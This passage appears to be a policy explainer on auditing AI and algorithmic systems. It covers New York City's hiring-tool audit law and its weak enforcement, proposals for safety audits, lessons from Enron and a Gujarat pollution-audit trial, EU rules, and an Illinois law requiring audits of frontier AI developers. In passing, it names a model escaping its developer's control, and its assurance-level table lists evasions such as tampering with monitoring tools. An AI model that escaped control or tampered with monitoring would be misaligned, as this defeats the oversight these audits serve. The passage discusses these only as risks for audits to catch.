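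In the earlier example, suppose the system had logged the 100 lost applicants but not their sex. With *s* = 56, *n* = 300 and *x* = 100, the women's rate could be from 14% to 39%. Compared with the men's 20%, the ratio could be from 0.70 to 1.95, so we could conclude very little from the reported 0.93. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the most pessimistic assumption, which is extreme, as the researchers say. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

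Ajunwa's mandatory tear-off sheet would close most of this gap. But the calculation covers only people the system logged, and the law does nothing about anyone left out of the log, such as the mother who could work only during school hours. A Local Law 144 audit would also miss a graduation-year menu that shuts out older applicants, because the audits do not cover age.

### Enforcement in New York

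The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the auditor's independence.

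Even with better call handling, enforcement would still depend on complaints, and applicants can complain only if they know that software assessed them and suspect that the employer broke the rules. They lack the information they would need for either a complaint or a lawsuit, so a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and cited limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts Local Law 144 audits, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better reviews of published audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

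That position may be changing. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a department with more money and staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment tools. This is evidence that the department has more capacity, but not yet that it is imposing penalties under Local Law 144.

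### Federal policy on disparate impact

In April 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so neither an order nor a memo can repeal it, and applicants can still sue. But the EEOC is now unlikely to certify hiring software for disparate impact, which supports Ajunwa's worry about relying on a federal agency.

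Private claimants therefore have to do more of the work, and they still need the employer's data. A current lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether software that scores applicants falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. If it does, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute the information a vendor holds about them. That would help someone whose profile contains an error, but it would not reveal how the software treated other applicants.

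## Choosing auditors and making them answerable

Job applicants who cannot see an employer's data must rely on an auditor who can, but under New York City's law the employer hires that auditor. Falco and colleagues address the same problem in fields where a failure can kill or ruin people.

### A safety audit modelled on accounting

Before a system goes into use, its developers and operators would list the ways it could hurt people and show how they had reduced each risk. They would have to consider everyone the system might affect, because developers can miss some dangers. If the system kept learning, they would check whether their original assumptions still held. Falco and colleagues suggest minimum specifications, like building codes, but acknowledge that nobody had yet written them for highly automated systems.

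The audit trail would work like an aircraft's flight recorder, and each industry would decide what to record. A medical device might log every keypress with the time and its sensor readings. Trading firms already record each trade, but might also have to record how software contributed to the decision. Investigators would still need witnesses and physical evidence. In 2021, social robotics had neither a standard recorder nor a standard way to investigate accidents. Falco and colleagues want companies to publish anonymised data on accidents and near misses. This goes further than aviation, where disclosing an individual incident is voluntary and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data.

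The third principle is adherence to local rules. A care robot, for example, might have to follow a city's privacy rules as well as national healthcare regulations. Experts and other interested parties would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into the pass-or-fail audit rules. Each industry would have a national oversight board to settle disputed cases, and local committees where needed. This would create many new regulators, but Falco and colleagues expect small, specialised boards to adapt faster than a single large one.

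Pass-or-fail rules leave an auditor little room to excuse a client. They suit questions such as whether a hospital kept its logs for a year. But an auditor can give a yes-or-no answer on whether the hospital reduced a risk far enough only if somebody has already set a threshold. Most of those thresholds would have to come from the specifications, which are still unwritten.

### Insurers, courts and agencies as enforcers

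Insurers need to know what caused an accident and who should pay. Falco and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that crashes because a local garage knocked its sensors out of line while repairing a flat tyre. An insurer could refuse to cover self-driving cars unless the operator had assessed the risks and kept continuous logs. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* suggests that insurers could also offer lower premiums for a documented safety record. Most companies buy insurance, so audits could spread without a new law.

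That depends on insurers being willing to cover AI risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that some insurers have begun moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. They think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models.

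Courts could enforce audits through negligence law. If a self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had failed to recognise, a court might decide that a careful operator would have kept a "guardian driver" in the front seat. As the technology improved, courts might expect other precautions, possibly including an audit. They would also have to decide who was liable. In medicine, the doctrine of "competent human intervention" has shifted liability from the makers of devices to the professionals who use them. Falco and colleagues also consider no-fault compensation, like schemes for injured workers, which would pay victims sooner and give companies less reason to hide mistakes.

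Government agencies could fine a company that refused an audit, or shut it down. Falco and colleagues would first try incentives, including tax breaks for companies that commission audits and conditions on public subsidies. But they model their proposal on financial regulation, which used compulsion. By their account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made public companies adopt standard accounting principles within 18 months of the principles' introduction in 1973. Incentives also appeal most to companies that expect to pass an audit.

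### What financial auditing shows

Falco and colleagues say little about what would happen to a dishonest auditor. When they wrote, AI auditors were not legally liable for falsifying information, and the main deterrent was the damage to their reputation if a system they had approved went wrong. Professional societies, trade organisations or government bodies could later license auditors and fine or disbar those who behaved unethically. Until then, reputation is a weak check, because a company that wants a favourable report may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

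Some of the group also disclose ties to the auditing movement. Ryan Carrier is the executive director of ForHumanity, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI, and Gregory Falco and Ben Shneiderman are ForHumanity fellows. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from other fields, though they do not refute the proposal.

The group cites financial auditing as evidence, writing that people trust audited accounts "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud (like Enron 2001)". That is a large exception, since investors need an auditor most when managers are dishonest. Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts, earned about $25 million from auditing it in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Anyone at Andersen who challenged the accounts was putting both sets of fees at risk.

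Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but that Congress did not adopt the idea. Financial auditing therefore provides much stronger support for licensing and supervising auditors than for relying on their reputations.

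### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission yearly environmental audits. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

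The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system and 240 stayed under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

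Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

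Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters cleaned up, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked serious penalties.

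Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, lenient auditors would still win more business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and re-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

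The trial is better evidence about auditors' incentives than about AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a week or two later, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether an AI company manages a risk well. Re-checks would work best for numbers such as the selection rates of a hiring tool. The company would have to keep the version of the tool and the data that the auditor examined, and a cryptographic commitment could prove that it had not altered them. Random assignment would also need adjusting, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

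### European rules on independence

The EU regulates auditors' conflicts of interest but still has the client pay for the audit. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor cannot sell the company related non-audit services in the twelve months before the audit or the twelve months after it. The same firm can audit a company for at most ten consecutive years. Gujarat set the limit at three years, and that failed to keep its auditors honest.

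The company must give its auditors access to relevant data and premises. If their opinion is less than positive, it has a month to explain how it will carry out their recommendations, or to justify refusing and propose alternatives. Companies published the first reports in late 2024, and large accounting firms had done most of the auditing. Auditors found several platforms in breach of some obligations, so they do not always give clean reports to the companies that pay them. But nobody can tell how many breaches the auditors missed without independent re-checks.

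The EU's AI Act (2024) relies less on outsiders. Providers of most of the high-risk systems it lists, including recruitment software, assess their own compliance. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, examine some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. These assessors must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice that commits them, with exceptions, to using independent evaluators. The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do so.

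### Illinois requires audits of leading developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. California and New York already required large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Illinois bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

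The audit duty begins in 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

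Every year the company must hire an independent auditor with demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

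Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers compliance with the Act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes a clause that limits it to the section on risk frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might never check whether the company reported its safety incidents on time.

On either reading, the company writes much of the standard it must meet. A developer with lax safety thresholds could pass by following them exactly. The Act also tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing such models. The phrase "substantially complied" gives the auditor, whom the company still chooses, more discretion than Falco and colleagues' pass-or-fail rules would.

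The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, including skipping the audit, and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit could cost $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might cost no more than having it done.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress could stop the experiment before it starts. The June 2026 draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks themselves, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

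### Grading the depth of an audit

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, with a small amount of internal information | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
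| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision of concern | Collusion; tampering with hardware or monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

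They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without further research.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer may run many versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, so a good report on its best-known product can mislead. HireVue's audit similarly left out the assessments built for individual clients. A report can also go out of date within days if the company changes a safety filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

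At AAL-2 and above, auditors would interview staff to learn whether a company follows its written policies, so employees would need to feel free to talk. The Illinois Act forbids retaliation against employees who disclose activities that violate it, but an auditor may also need candid answers about practices that are legal.

### Supervising, paying and protecting auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit oversight board modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who fall short. The board could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having them repeat it, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want many board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries,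 and several governments to share the power to appoint and remove members, so that the board is harder for industry or any one government to capture. Falco and colleagues propose a separate board for each industry, which would suit medical devices or cars better than a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and schools all use.

Making auditors financially independent is harder. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Few companies develop frontier models, so a specialist auditor could easily exceed that share. Many of the experts also own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also require someone other than the audited company to pay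 for audits at AAL-3 and above. They called for progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026, but the Illinois Act still has the developer hire the auditor. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

Falco and colleagues worry about auditors who lie, while Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer might sue an honest auditor over a damaging report. A small audit firm could respond by refusing to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that it does not leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for the same harm. A statute can address both concerns by protecting honest mistakes and punishing false reports. Brundage and colleagues also warn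 against giving developers broad immunity in return for a shallow audit.

### Public or private auditors

A public auditor does not depend on clients for future business, and legislators can give it the power to demand documents. It can also handle classified information, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues think governments will probably have to take part in AAL-4 audits. But Ajunwa preferred a private certifier, partly because a new administration can weaken a public one. New York City's regulator missed most of the possible violations that the state's auditors found, and Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing.

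Hiring auditors is also difficult because AI companies pay far more than most governments can. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under a publicly authorised board that can offer higher salaries than a government agency. The Gujarat trial supports a similar division of labour. Private firms took the measurements, but they became much more truthful once someone other than the client assigned them, paid them and checked their work.
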